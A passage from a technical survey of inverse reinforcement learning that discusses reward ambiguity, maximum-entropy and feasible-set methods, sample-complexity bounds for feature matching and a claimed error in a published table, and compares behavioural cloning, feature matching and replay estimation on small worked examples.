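The costs no longer have to sum to 1, because in this model their size describes how consistent the expert is. One equation cannot determine both costs. The table shows four pairs that fit perfectly, each with the model's prediction for the new start.

| Road cost r | Gravel cost g | Gravel's share of r + g | Detour from demonstrated start | Crossing from new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
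| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 75% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 0.84 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 4.10 | 0.80 | 75% | 98% |

As r grows, gravel's share of the total falls towards 0.75. The possible shares therefore range from 0.75 to 1, as for the optimal expert, except that 0.75 is approached but never reached. The entropy rule cannot distinguish between the rows, because every row gives the same distribution over the demonstrated routes and so the same entropy. The weights a program returns depend on details such as where its search begins. Gradient ascent from zero weights ends at (0.33, −0.11), which rewards the robot for driving on road and predicts a crossing on 6% of trips from the new start.

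Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as finding "a most non-committal reward function" among the many consistent with the demonstrations. In this example, "non-committal" fits the distribution over routes, which includes no assumptions beyond the feature counts. It doesn't fit the reward, because the weights set a specific penalty for gravel.

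The model's probabilities describe how the expert's choices vary, not how uncertain the observer is about the reward. The 25% on the short route means that the expert will take it on a quarter of trips, not that there is a 25% chance that the expert prefers gravel. An observer who knew the reward exactly would give the same 25%, and a million more trips would not reduce it. More trips would reduce uncertainty about the reward, or at least the part that comes from a short record.

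### What standard errors could add

Maximum entropy fits its weights by maximum likelihood, so a statistician could calculate standard errors for them. For example, Ziebart and colleagues learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment from the Pittsburgh taxi data. A standard error would estimate how much that figure might change if they had recorded a different set of trips.

This would be an improvement for the part of the reward that the data can constrain. If the delivery expert takes three detours in four trips, the estimate of g − 3r is 1.10 with a standard error of 1.15, and the usual 95% interval for the detour rate runs from 24% to 97%. With 300 detours in 400 trips, the interval narrows to between 71% and 79%, but the estimate is the same, so a list of fitted weights alone would not show the difference.

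The interval does not show which row of the table is right. If the road cost rises by 1 and the gravel cost by 3, the probability of every demonstrated trip stays the same, so the data contain no information in that direction and the standard error there is infinite. A well-designed program would report that the calculation has failed, which is a useful warning. But many programs add a penalty on large weights, which produces a finite standard error that reflects only the designer's choice of penalty.

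Ziebart and colleagues note that standard inequalities limit the sampling error in the empirical counts, and that allowing for this error amounts to adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, with a stronger penalty on features whose counts are less certain. This protects against fitting noise, but the result is still one weight vector. In the delivery example, a very light and equal penalty on both weights would give about (0.37, 0), which rewards road and ignores gravel, because these weights produce 3-to-1 odds with the smallest penalty.

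Standard errors are also reliable only if the model of the expert is correct. If the expert takes the short route only when a delivery is late, the exponential formula treats a sensible decision as a random error, and more data will make the wrong answer look more precise. Skalse and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own results, since people are rarely perfectly optimal or random in exactly the way the formula requires.

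### How much behaviour can reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the two uncertainties by assuming the first task is finished. They suppose that an observer knows the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state, and ask which rewards could have produced it. Their expert gets a bonus for entropy, with weight λ, and so chooses every action with some positive probability. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits both the expert's behaviour and v as the value of each state:

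f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. An action can be attractive because it gives a high reward now or because it leads to a good state, and the expert's choices show only the total of the two. Since v can be any function of the state, the behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so 100 remain undetermined.

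Skalse and colleagues reach a matching result for two models of an imperfect expert, the entropy-seeking model and the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir use. One remaining freedom in the reward is potential shaping, which assigns each state a potential and adds to each move's reward the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The potential is zero where a trip ends, so the discounted additions over a complete trip cancel except for the potential of the starting state. All trips from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, regardless of length.

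A perfect expert reveals even less. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any expert who maximizes reward. A reward that gives a fixed amount for each of the expert's actions and nothing for any other also fits. The delivery example shows why mistakes are informative. An expert who always takes the detour reveals only that g ≥ 3r, while one who takes it 75% of the time reveals the exact value of g − 3r, if the model of the mistakes is right.

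Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when maximum-entropy behaviour determines the reward. If actions have deterministic outcomes and there is one starting state, the behaviour determines the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a shared constant. These totals determine the rewards of individual states and actions only if the trajectories are varied enough to give a system of linear equations with a unique solution. The two routes in the delivery example are too few. If the expert also drove from the new start and crossed on 80% of those trips, a second equation would leave only the row of the table with r = 0.5.

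When outcomes are random, even the total reward of each trajectory can be impossible to determine from the expert's behavior. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to a uniformly random next state. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but no action makes it more likely, so the entropy-seeking expert acts completely at random, as would an expert with no preferences.

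Data from more than one environment can supply the missing information about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two entropy-seeking experts have the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities, their behaviour usually determines the reward up to a constant. The two settings have to differ enough to separate immediate reward from future reward. If they barely differ, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward, so a result that holds with perfect knowledge may be of little use with a dozen demonstrations.

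A known reference point can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result that the reward is fully determined if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. That condition supplies one equation per state, exactly the number missing in Cao and colleagues' count. A hospital could meet it only if it had a reference policy whose expected reward was zero in every state, and the demonstrations cannot confirm that.

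### Keeping every reward that fits

Recent papers often use "feasible reward set" to mean all the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. In the detour example with an optimal expert, this set is the range of gravel costs from 0.75 to 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers how a robot should act in a new environment when it has only this set. It sorts existing methods into three groups, which give different answers at the new start.

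"Best-case" methods pick any reward in the set and plan with it. If the pick is g = 1, the robot takes the 10-cell detour and could lose as much as 1.25. "Worst-case" methods minimize the largest possible loss. Here the robot crosses the gravel on 5 trips in 9 and takes the detour on the rest, which limits its expected loss to 0.56 whatever the true value of g. "On-average" methods minimize the average loss over the set. If every value of g in the range has equal weight, crossing has an average loss of 0.22 and the detour 0.35, so the robot crosses.

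A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that does best on average can be found by optimizing for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. In the example, the centroid is g = 0.875, which makes crossing better by 0.125. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under three common models of the expert and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations.

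The average depends on how the designer weights the rewards, and even equal weights can favour one policy in advance. If the designer gives equal weight to all gravel penalties from 0 to 1 before seeing any trips, the short route is better for three quarters of them, so the designer has assumed 3-to-1 odds that the expert will take it. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common uniform weighting has this kind of bias, and construct weightings that favour no policy in advance.

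The centroid is a more principled choice than an arbitrary reward from the set, but it is still a point estimate. A robot that stores only g = 0.875 will cross, with no record that crossing is wrong for 44% of the range and can lose as much as 1 in reward. The robot has to store the set as well to keep a measure of doubt.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the set of rewards but does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far from optimal they may be, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. If the delivery expert may lose up to 0.2 by taking the detour, the range of gravel costs widens to between 0.7 and 1. A second demonstrator who crosses from the new start, and loses at most 0.1 by doing so, would rule out every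 cost above 0.9.

More data can shrink the set but never enlarge it, as one would want from a measure of doubt. The paper also constructs cases in which a maximum-entropy estimator keeps a fixed error, while the paper's bound on the error of the retained set can be made arbitrarily small. But the set is reliable only if the declared limits are correct. If the expert in the example really loses 0.4 by taking the detour, the true gravel cost is 0.65 and the method has already excluded it. The set also still contains rewards that explain nothing, such as a constant reward. It separates possible rewards from impossible ones but, unlike a posterior, does not assign them probabilities.

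### When the reward does not matter

None of this need be a problem for a robot that will do the same job in the same place. Every gravel cost between 0.75 and 1 makes the detour an optimal choice from the demonstrated start, so an engineer who only wants good deliveries from there has no reason to find out the true cost. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. They find that most of the data sources they study leave little enough ambiguity to compute an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

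Feature matching has an advantage here over planning with a reward from the feasible set. A robot that matches the expert's feature expectations performs as well as the expert under every reward the features can express, including the true one. A reward from the feasible set could be equal everywhere, which would make any behavior optimal for a robot planning with it.

This defence is hard to reconcile with Abbeel and Ng's reason for learning a reward, which was that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The city-crossing robot in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook also relies on transfer. But the guarantee for feature matching covers only the original environment, where the reward is not needed.

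Skalse and colleagues find that transfer can fail badly. Suppose an action ends on dry ground half the time and on ice half the time. The demonstrations constrain only the average of the two rewards, so +5 for dry ground and −5 for ice fits as well as zero for both. If the action ends on dry ground 90% of the time in the robot's new environment, it is worth 4 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Replacing 5 with a larger number increases the error, without limit. This result applies when the reward can depend on where a particular action leads. Abbeel and Ng's rewards depend only on the state, which rules this out, but the new start in the detour example caused trouble even with state-only rewards.

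Even in the original environment, the defence applies only to a policy that matches the expert. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to save battery by taking the short route from the demonstrated start. The policy loss of doing so is 4g − 3, which is 0 if g = 0.75 and 1 if g = 1. Even an unlimited number of demonstrations from an expert who always takes the detour would not distinguish between these two values of g.

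## How many demonstrations do the guarantees require?

More demonstrations cannot settle which of several equally good explanations is right, but they do reduce the sampling error in the empirical feature counts. Abbeel and Ng prove how many are enough to make a large error unlikely. Their theorem takes a tolerance ε and a probability of failure δ. It says that the expert has to give at least

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

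demonstrations, where k is the number of features and ln is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is then at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1.

### Deriving the number

The proof begins with one feature. Its discounted total on any trip lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ) gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of m independent numbers of this kind can stray from its true mean:

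P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

With 100 demonstrations, the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most 27%. With 200 it is at most 3.7%.

All k counts have to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the bounds for the individual counts, 2k exp(−2τ²m). With 200 demonstrations, this limit rises from 3.7% for one feature to 29% for eight. Increasing the number of demonstrations to 300 brings the limit for eight features down to 4%.

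Next, the errors in single counts have to become a straight-line distance, because that is what the three-line proof of feature matching uses. If each of k numbers is off by at most x, the distance is at most √k × x. Abbeel and Ng want the empirical counts to lie within ε/2 of the expert's true ones, so each count may be off by at most ε/(2√k). After multiplying by (1 − γ), this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting it into the union bound and requiring the result to be at most δ gives

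2k exp(−m ε²(1 − γ)² / (2k)) ≤ δ

and solving for m gives the theorem.

The other half of ε is for the algorithm, which runs until its feature counts are within ε/2 of the empirical ones. The learner's counts are therefore within ε of the expert's, and the three-line proof uses this to bound the difference in their values.

Under this formula, increasing accuracy takes many more demonstrations than increasing confidence. With eight features, lowering the risk of failure from 5% to 0.1% takes 68% more demonstrations. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

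### A bound that hardly depends on the number of features

Syed and Schapire avoid the factor √k by measuring the error in the counts by its largest entry instead of by straight-line distance. If no count is off by more than x and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the value is off by at most x, however many features there are. Their condition is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting several other errors:

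ε′ = (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) / 3

Here ε_F is the error in computing a policy's feature expectations, ε_P is the planner's shortfall from the best policy, ε_H is the error from cutting trajectories short, and ε_R is the largest part of the reward that the features fail to express. With γ = 0.9 and a target of ε = 1, an ε_R of 0.01 raises the required number of demonstrations by 56%. If ε_R is 0.05, the subtraction leaves nothing, and the theorem offers no guarantee for any number of demonstrations.

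If all the other errors are zero, ε′ is ε/3 and the condition becomes

m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

This is Abbeel and Ng's formula with 18 in place of 2k, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features. With 80 features, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires almost nine times as many.

Syed and Schapire's setting differs in two ways that affect the constant. Their features range from −1 to 1, which doubles the range and quadruples the number of demonstrations that Hoeffding's inequality requires. To allow for weights of unknown sign, the designer also has to add the negative of every feature and one feature that is always zero. This turns eight features into 17 and raises the number of demonstrations required by 13%. This second increase is avoidable because the error in a feature's count is the same size as the error in its negative's count.

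Syed and Schapire proved the result for their own game-theoretic algorithm. They wrote only that they believed the part about sample size also holds for Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, but Brown and Niekum state this as fact.

### What a fixed number of demonstrations guarantees

An engineer usually has a fixed set of demonstrations and wants to know what they guarantee. Brown and Niekum therefore solve both conditions for ε:

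Abbeel and Ng: ε = 1/(1 − γ) × √( (2k/m) ln(2k/δ) )

Syed and Schapire: ε = 3/(1 − γ) × √( (2/m) ln(2k/δ) )

Each test world is a 9×9 grid with eight terrain features, exactly one of which is active in each cell. The discount factor is 0.9, and a move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The expert is optimal, so loss relative to the expert equals policy loss. With k = 8, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 96/√m and 102/√m.

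With a single demonstration, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss is 96 and Syed and Schapire's is 102, although the largest possible loss is 10. Abbeel and Ng's bound doesn't fall below 10 until the expert has given 93 demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's until 104. Even then, they exclude only the very worst policies. To limit the loss to a tenth of the possible range, a hospital would need 9,230 recorded lifts under Abbeel and Ng's bound and 10,383 under Syed and Schapire's.

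The discount factor γ does not affect how many demonstrations the bounds need before they stop being vacuous. The largest possible loss and both values of ε are all proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so this factor cancels out. Abbeel and Ng's bound becomes informative after 2k ln(2k/δ) demonstrations. Their driving simulation had 15 features, which puts the threshold at 192 demonstrations, but it used one two-minute demonstration for each driving style.

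A long horizon matters when the tolerance is an absolute amount, such as the penalty for one collision. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the possible range by 10, and keeping ε fixed then takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

### A published comparison, and an error in it

Brown and Niekum used their 200 random grid worlds to compare the second bound with their own, which they compute from a posterior over rewards. In each world, they used the projection algorithm to get the evaluation policy. The table shows the figures they report for Syed and Schapire's bound next to the values that the two formulas give.

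| | Abbeel and Ng, from the formula | Syed and Schapire, from the formula | Syed and Schapire, as printed by Brown and Niekum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound with 1 demonstration | 96.1 | 101.9 | 142.59 |
| Bound with 5 demonstrations | 43.0 | 45.6 | 63.77 |
| Bound with 9 demonstrations | 32.0 | 34.0 | 47.53 |
| Demonstrations needed for a bound of 0.9372 | about 10,500 | about 11,800 | 23,146 |

The target of 0.9372 is the posterior-based bound after one demonstration.

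The last two columns should agree, but they do not. Multiplying each printed bound by √m gives 142.59, so the bounds are proportional to 1/√m, as expected, but the constant is 40% larger than the one in Brown and Niekum's appendix. The printed number of demonstrations is therefore about twice what the appendix formula requires. Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reprints the same table and formula without comment.

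Using δ = 0.95 instead of 0.05 may partly explain the discrepancy. The appendix formula then gives 71.30 for one demonstration, and twice that is 142.59. Both texts call δ a "confidence level", although in the formula it has to be the probability of failure, so it would have been easy to enter the wrong one. This doesn't explain the doubling, but the code for the experiments is public, so it should be possible to trace the source.

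Correcting the mistake doesn't make the bound informative. With nine demonstrations, 34.0 and 47.53 are both vacuous, because any bound above 10 must hold. Brown and Niekum's report that the bound held in every world is therefore no evidence that it is useful. Their abstract claims that the posterior method needs "several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations", and this still holds, since one demonstration instead of 11,800 is a reduction of four orders of magnitude.

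The printed figures exaggerate the gain in tightness, though. With one demonstration, the bound of 142.59 is about 150 times the posterior-based bound, but the loss cannot exceed 10 even without demonstrations. The posterior-based bound is about 11 times tighter than that limit.

The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumption that demonstrations are independent and start at random from the expert's starting distribution, because Brown and Niekum took the nine possible starting cells in turn. Nine demonstrations cover every starting cell once, but one or five leave some out. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't bound the resulting error in the feature counts, because that error isn't random.

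### Where the looseness comes from

Brown and Niekum describe these bounds as "extremely loose in practice" in their conference slides. Some of the looseness comes from how the proofs add up errors. For eight features, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put every count within 17/√m of its true value with 95% probability. Abbeel and Ng's 96 is 17 multiplied by 2, because half of ε is set aside for the algorithm, and by √8, to convert to straight-line distance. Syed and Schapire's 102 is 17 multiplied by 2, for the wider range of the features, and by 3, for the division of ε.

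A tighter argument avoids these factors. The difference in value between learner and expert is at most the largest difference between the learner's counts and the empirical counts, plus the largest error in the empirical counts. The first part is known once the algorithm stops, so there is no need to set aside a fixed share of the error for it. If the learner matches the empirical counts exactly, the bound for m demonstrations is 17/√m. It stops being vacuous at three demonstrations and reaches 0.9372 at 329.

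This is far fewer than 11,800, but 329 lifts are still a lot for a nurse to demonstrate. The remaining looseness comes from information that the inequality does not use.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each count, so it must hold even for an expert who collects the maximum amount of a feature on half of all trips and none on the others. Most experts are more consistent than that. If the true spread is a tenth as large, roughly a hundredth as many demonstrations would give the same accuracy. An engineer with three demonstrations can't take much advantage of this, because three trips are too few to measure the spread reliably.

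The formulas also don't use the transition probabilities, even though the robot has a map that shows which outcomes are random. Suppose every action has only one possible outcome, every trip starts in the same cell and the expert always takes the same route. The first demonstration then gives the expert's feature expectations exactly and every later one repeats it, but the published bound after one demonstration is still 96.

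The guarantees also depend on the expert's actions only through the feature counts. An expert delivery driver who passes up a short cut over gravel gives evidence about how heavily the reward penalizes gravel. An expert who drives over the same ground on a road with no turnings gives no such evidence, yet has identical feature counts.

Finally, m in the theorems is the number of whole trajectories, not the number of steps within them. Each of Abbeel and Ng's two-minute driving demonstrations contained 1,200 recorded moments, and the car met traffic repeatedly, so one trajectory can contain many examples of how the driver responds to a slower car. It still adds only one to m, the same as a trajectory with a single encounter.

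### What the guarantees do not require

The bounds are loose partly because they assume so little. They contain no term for the number of states, so with eight features they require the same number of demonstrations for a 9×9 grid as for Abbeel and Ng's 128×128 grid, which has 16,384 cells. Learning the expert's action separately for each cell would require seeing the expert in every one.

The saving in demonstrations depends on having few features. If every cell of the 9×9 grid had its own feature, Abbeel and Ng's bound would be vacuous with fewer than 1,310 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's would need only 146, but this figure assumes a normalisation in which the absolute values of the 81 weights sum to 1. If each cell's reward could be as large as 1 regardless of the others, the bound on the loss would be up to 81 times larger.

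The bounds also need no prior distribution over rewards and no model of the expert's mistakes. They limit only the loss relative to the expert, so they still hold if the expert brakes too late or misjudges gravel. Brown and Niekum's appendix replaces the expert's policy with the optimal one. That is correct for their simulated experts, but a hospital could not assume that a nurse acts optimally.

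The published formulas don't depend on what the demonstrations contain. A hospital could calculate 96/√m before recording the first lift, and the result would be the same whether the recordings turned out nearly identical or very different. This helps in planning how many demonstrations to collect, but a hospital that relies on the figure to decide about a particular robot leaves the evidence in the recordings unused.

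### Building the sampling error into the learner

The methods above match the empirical counts as closely as they can and account for sampling error separately. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) allow for this error in the matching condition itself. Their learner looks for a distribution P over trajectories whose expected count for each feature i is within a margin ε_i of the empirical count. Among these distributions, it picks the one with the smallest relative entropy, Σ P(ζ) ln(P(ζ)/Q(ζ)), from a baseline distribution Q, such as the behaviour of a robot that acts at random.

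The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n demonstrations of H steps and confidence δ, it is

ε_i = √( −ln(1 − δ) / (2n) ) × (1 − γ^(H+1)) / (1 − γ) × (largest value of feature i − smallest value)

In this formula δ has to be a confidence such as 0.95, but Boularias and colleagues later describe it as a limit on the probability of a large error. Using 0.05 instead of 0.95 would make the margin less than a sixth as wide, and Hoeffding's inequality would then guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 95%. The same ambiguity about δ may explain the mismatch in Brown and Niekum's table.

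The formula also covers only an error in one direction in a single count, so 1 − δ has to be divided by 2k to cover k features in both directions. For the eight-feature grid, this gives the familiar 17/√n. The learner's counts may differ from the empirical counts by that much, and the empirical counts may differ from the expert's by the same amount, so the loss relative to the expert is at most 34/√n. This bound stops being vacuous at 12 demonstrations. The limit given by Boularias and colleagues, Σ ε_i|θ_i|, where θ_i are the reward weights, covers only the first of these two gaps.

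When outcomes are random, P can give extra probability to lucky outcomes that no choice of actions would make more likely, because it is a distribution over complete trajectories. A policy extracted from P may then have feature counts outside the margin, and the limit does not apply to it.

The margin affects both the guarantee and what the robot learns. If a feature's count is already within its margin when the feature has no weight, the weight stays at zero. Otherwise, the learner moves the count only to the edge of the margin. The margin has the same effect as the penalty on absolute weights that Ziebart and colleagues had suggested, with the number of demonstrations setting the penalty's strength.

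In one experiment, Boularias and colleagues used ten 40-step demonstrations on a simulated racetrack, with γ = 0.99. At 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 39% of the largest possible count. If the expert never leaves the track and a randomly driven car is off it for 30% of the discounted time, the difference falls within the margin, so a learner using this margin could assign no penalty to leaving the track. The car never leaves the track in the demonstrations, but ten demonstrations are too few for Hoeffding's inequality to establish that the expert avoids leaving it.

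## How well do the learned policies perform with few demonstrations?

Policies learned from a few demonstrations often perform well, even though the guarantees are vacuous at that sample size. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on 128×128 grids divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each. On average, about six regions in each grid had a positive reward and the rest had none. The robot could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and took it in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert was optimal.

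With 64 features, Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives no useful limit at 95% confidence until the expert has provided 1,005 trajectories. In their experiment, which averaged results over 20 grids, the algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. It needed even fewer when they specified in advance which regions had non-zero rewards.

Copying the expert directly took far more data than feature matching. The simplest copying method repeats the expert's action in cells where it has seen the expert and moves at random everywhere else. A 100-step trajectory, roughly the horizon implied by the discount factor, covers at most 0.6% of the cells. Two other methods copied the expert's actions region by region. This helped at first, but neither method ever reached the expert's performance, because one rule per region is too crude to reproduce the expert's policy. The feature-matching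 robot only had to learn how much time the expert spends in each region. It could then plan a route from any cell, because it already had a map with all the transition probabilities.

The score in this experiment is the value of the best policy on the algorithm's list. Abbeel and Ng could identify that policy because they knew the true reward. A hospital using the algorithm would not know the true reward, so it might pick a worse policy from the list.

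Abbeel and Ng's highway test had no true reward. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Sometimes the only way to avoid a collision was to leave the road. The features recorded the car's lane, or the side on which it had left the road, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. For each style, they picked one of the learned policies by inspection. The table gives the share of time in collision and the position on the road where the demonstrator and learner differed most.

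| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Largest difference in position (demonstrator, learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Left lane (13%, 9%) |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | Middle lane (47%, 32%) |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | Right lane (71%, 74%) |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | Off the road, right (71%, 73%) |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | None (100%, 100%) |

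The learner reproduced every style recognisably, though not exactly. In the nasty style, which aimed to hit cars, the learner hit them more often than its demonstrator did and spent much less time in the middle lane. In the nice style, the learner's collision frequency of 0.0001 is one recorded moment in 10,000, or about one every 17 minutes of driving. The demonstrator had no collisions in two minutes, but that is too short to establish a rate for an event this rare.

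### When the learner copies an accident

Empirical counts from a few demonstrations depend partly on chance, and a learner that matches them closely also reproduces the random variation. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong in a task with two states and two actions.

The learner can be pictured as a drone, and the two states as open air and trees. The expert always takes the green action, which leads to either state with equal probability. If the drone is among the trees, the red action keeps it there. In the version Swamy and colleagues use for their proof, the drone stays wherever the first step takes it, and each later step in open air earns a reward of 1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every flight starts among the trees.

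With 10 demonstrations, the chance of an exact 5–5 split between open air and trees is only 24.6%. The standard deviation of the observed share is 0.16, so a 6–4 or 7–3 split is not unusual. Suppose six of the ten flights end up among the trees. A learner that always takes green will end up there half the time, which doesn't match the demonstrations. If it takes red on 20% of flights, its share is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which matches exactly. Over 100 later steps, the expert earns 50 on average and the learner earns 40, because the learner sometimes takes red, an action that appears in no demonstration.

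A learner that also matches actions can have the same problem. Taking red on 20% of flights creates a mismatch at the first step, where the share of green is 0.2 too low and the share of red 0.2 too high. But it removes a mismatch of 0.2 at every later step (0.1 for each state). This reduces the total mismatch whenever there are more than two later steps, and Swamy and colleagues state their result for trips of at least four steps. If the features describe only the state, as Abbeel and Ng's do, taking red creates no mismatch at the first step to offset the later reduction.

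Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. The expert took green ten times out of ten, so the cloned policy always takes green and loses nothing. Matching loses points only when the trees are over-represented, which happens in 38% of sets of ten demonstrations. Its average loss over all possible sets is about 6 of the expert's 50 points, falling to about 0.6 with 1,000 demonstrations.

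### Worst-case rates

Cloning is weak in a different way, because it has no information about what to do in states the demonstrations missed, and one wrong move can take the robot into more of them. Suppose there are N demonstrations and each trip has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, one visit is enough to learn the action there, so the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state at any given step falls as 1/N. The robot can meet one at any of the H steps, and a mistake there can lose the reward from up to H steps. The worst-case loss relative to the expert is therefore on the order of H²/N.

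The worst case for matching is H/√N, because the error in an average falls only as 1/√N and can affect the reward at each of the H steps. Matching is this slow on the two-state task, so a better proof would not improve the rate.

Swamy and colleagues' own method, replay estimation, achieves a loss that scales as the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N. The table compares the three methods for H = 100, where no policy can lose more than 100. It leaves out constant factors and the number of states, so the figures show how the losses shrink but can't be used to predict a particular robot's loss.

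| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cloning needs H² demonstrations (10,000 here) to catch up with matching. Replay estimation overtakes matching at H demonstrations (100 here), so its better rate does not help a nurse who can record only ten lifts. An engineer cannot get replay estimation's rate by training a cloned policy and a matched policy and keeping the better one, because a single task can contain both the difficulty that hurts cloning and the one that hurts matching.

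### Replaying the expert's actions

In the drone example, the expert's choice of action was certain and only the outcome was random. A simulator can repeat the same action as often as needed, so replay estimation uses one to get better feature counts before matching begins.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a cloned policy, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each state. The score is high where the cloned policy probably agrees with the expert.
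3. Run the cloned policy many times in the simulator. Weight each step by the product of the scores of all states up to that point.
4. Weight each step in the second half of the demonstrations by one minus the same product.
5. Add the two weighted averages and find a policy that matches the total.

The product of scores matters because a simulated trip resembles the expert's only if the cloned policy has been reliable at every step so far. Where it has been unreliable, the counts come from the real demonstrations and include their noise.

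For the drone, 10,000 simulated flights reduce the standard deviation of the share from 0.16 to 0.005. A learner that matches the new counts would typically take red on about 1% of flights at most. But a simulator with the wrong transition probabilities gives wrong counts however many flights it runs.

In larger tasks, most states appear in no demonstration, so the score has to generalise. Swamy and colleagues train several cloned policies from different starting points and give a low score to states where the policies disagree. This method did better than plain matching on noisy versions of two simulated walking robots. Their theory for such tasks assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known family with adjustable parameters, and that the expert spends little time in states where a small change in those parameters would change the action.

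This improvement requires the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that for any algorithm that imitates from features alone, there is a task where the number of demonstrations has to grow at least as fast as 1/ε² to bring the loss down to ε, even if the algorithm knows the transition probabilities. This is the same rate as in Abbeel and Ng's theorem.

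### Why one trajectory can be enough

Worst-case rates describe the hardest tasks, and many tasks are easier. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates why. Xu and colleagues count Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as an early example of adversarial imitation, the family that includes generative adversarial imitation learning. Their own version minimises the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies at each time step.

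One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump forward without falling. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, behavioral cloning fell short of the expert's total reward by 2,543 on average, and matching by 33. As the task length increased from 100 to 2,000 steps, cloning's shortfall grew from 3 to 6,241. Matching's shortfall showed no clear trend, and in two of the four cases matching slightly outperformed the expert.

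Xu and colleagues explain this with tasks in which a wrong action has permanent consequences, as when Hopper falls. For example, a robot might have a two-step task with two good states and one bad state. It starts in either good state with equal probability. The right action earns a reward of 1 and leads to either good state with equal probability, while the wrong action earns nothing and leaves the robot in the bad state permanently. If there are two demonstrations and both happen to start in the first good state, neither shows what to do at the first step in the second good state.

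Cloning has no example to copy in the unfamiliar state, so it picks an action at random. It picks the wrong one on a quarter of all trips and loses both rewards each time, for an average loss of 0.5. For matching, let β be the probability of taking the right action in that state. At the first step, β doesn't affect the total mismatch, because the demonstrations contain neither action there. At the second step it does, because a wrong action has taken the robot to the bad state, where the expert never goes. The total mismatch is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1, so matching learns the right action without a demonstration of it.

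The same reasoning applies to every step except the last, because no later step can reveal a mistake there. The expected loss is therefore at most about one step's reward, regardless of the number of steps. In a test with 19 good states, one bad state, 1,000 steps and a single demonstration, cloning had a loss of 999 and matching had a loss of 0.71.

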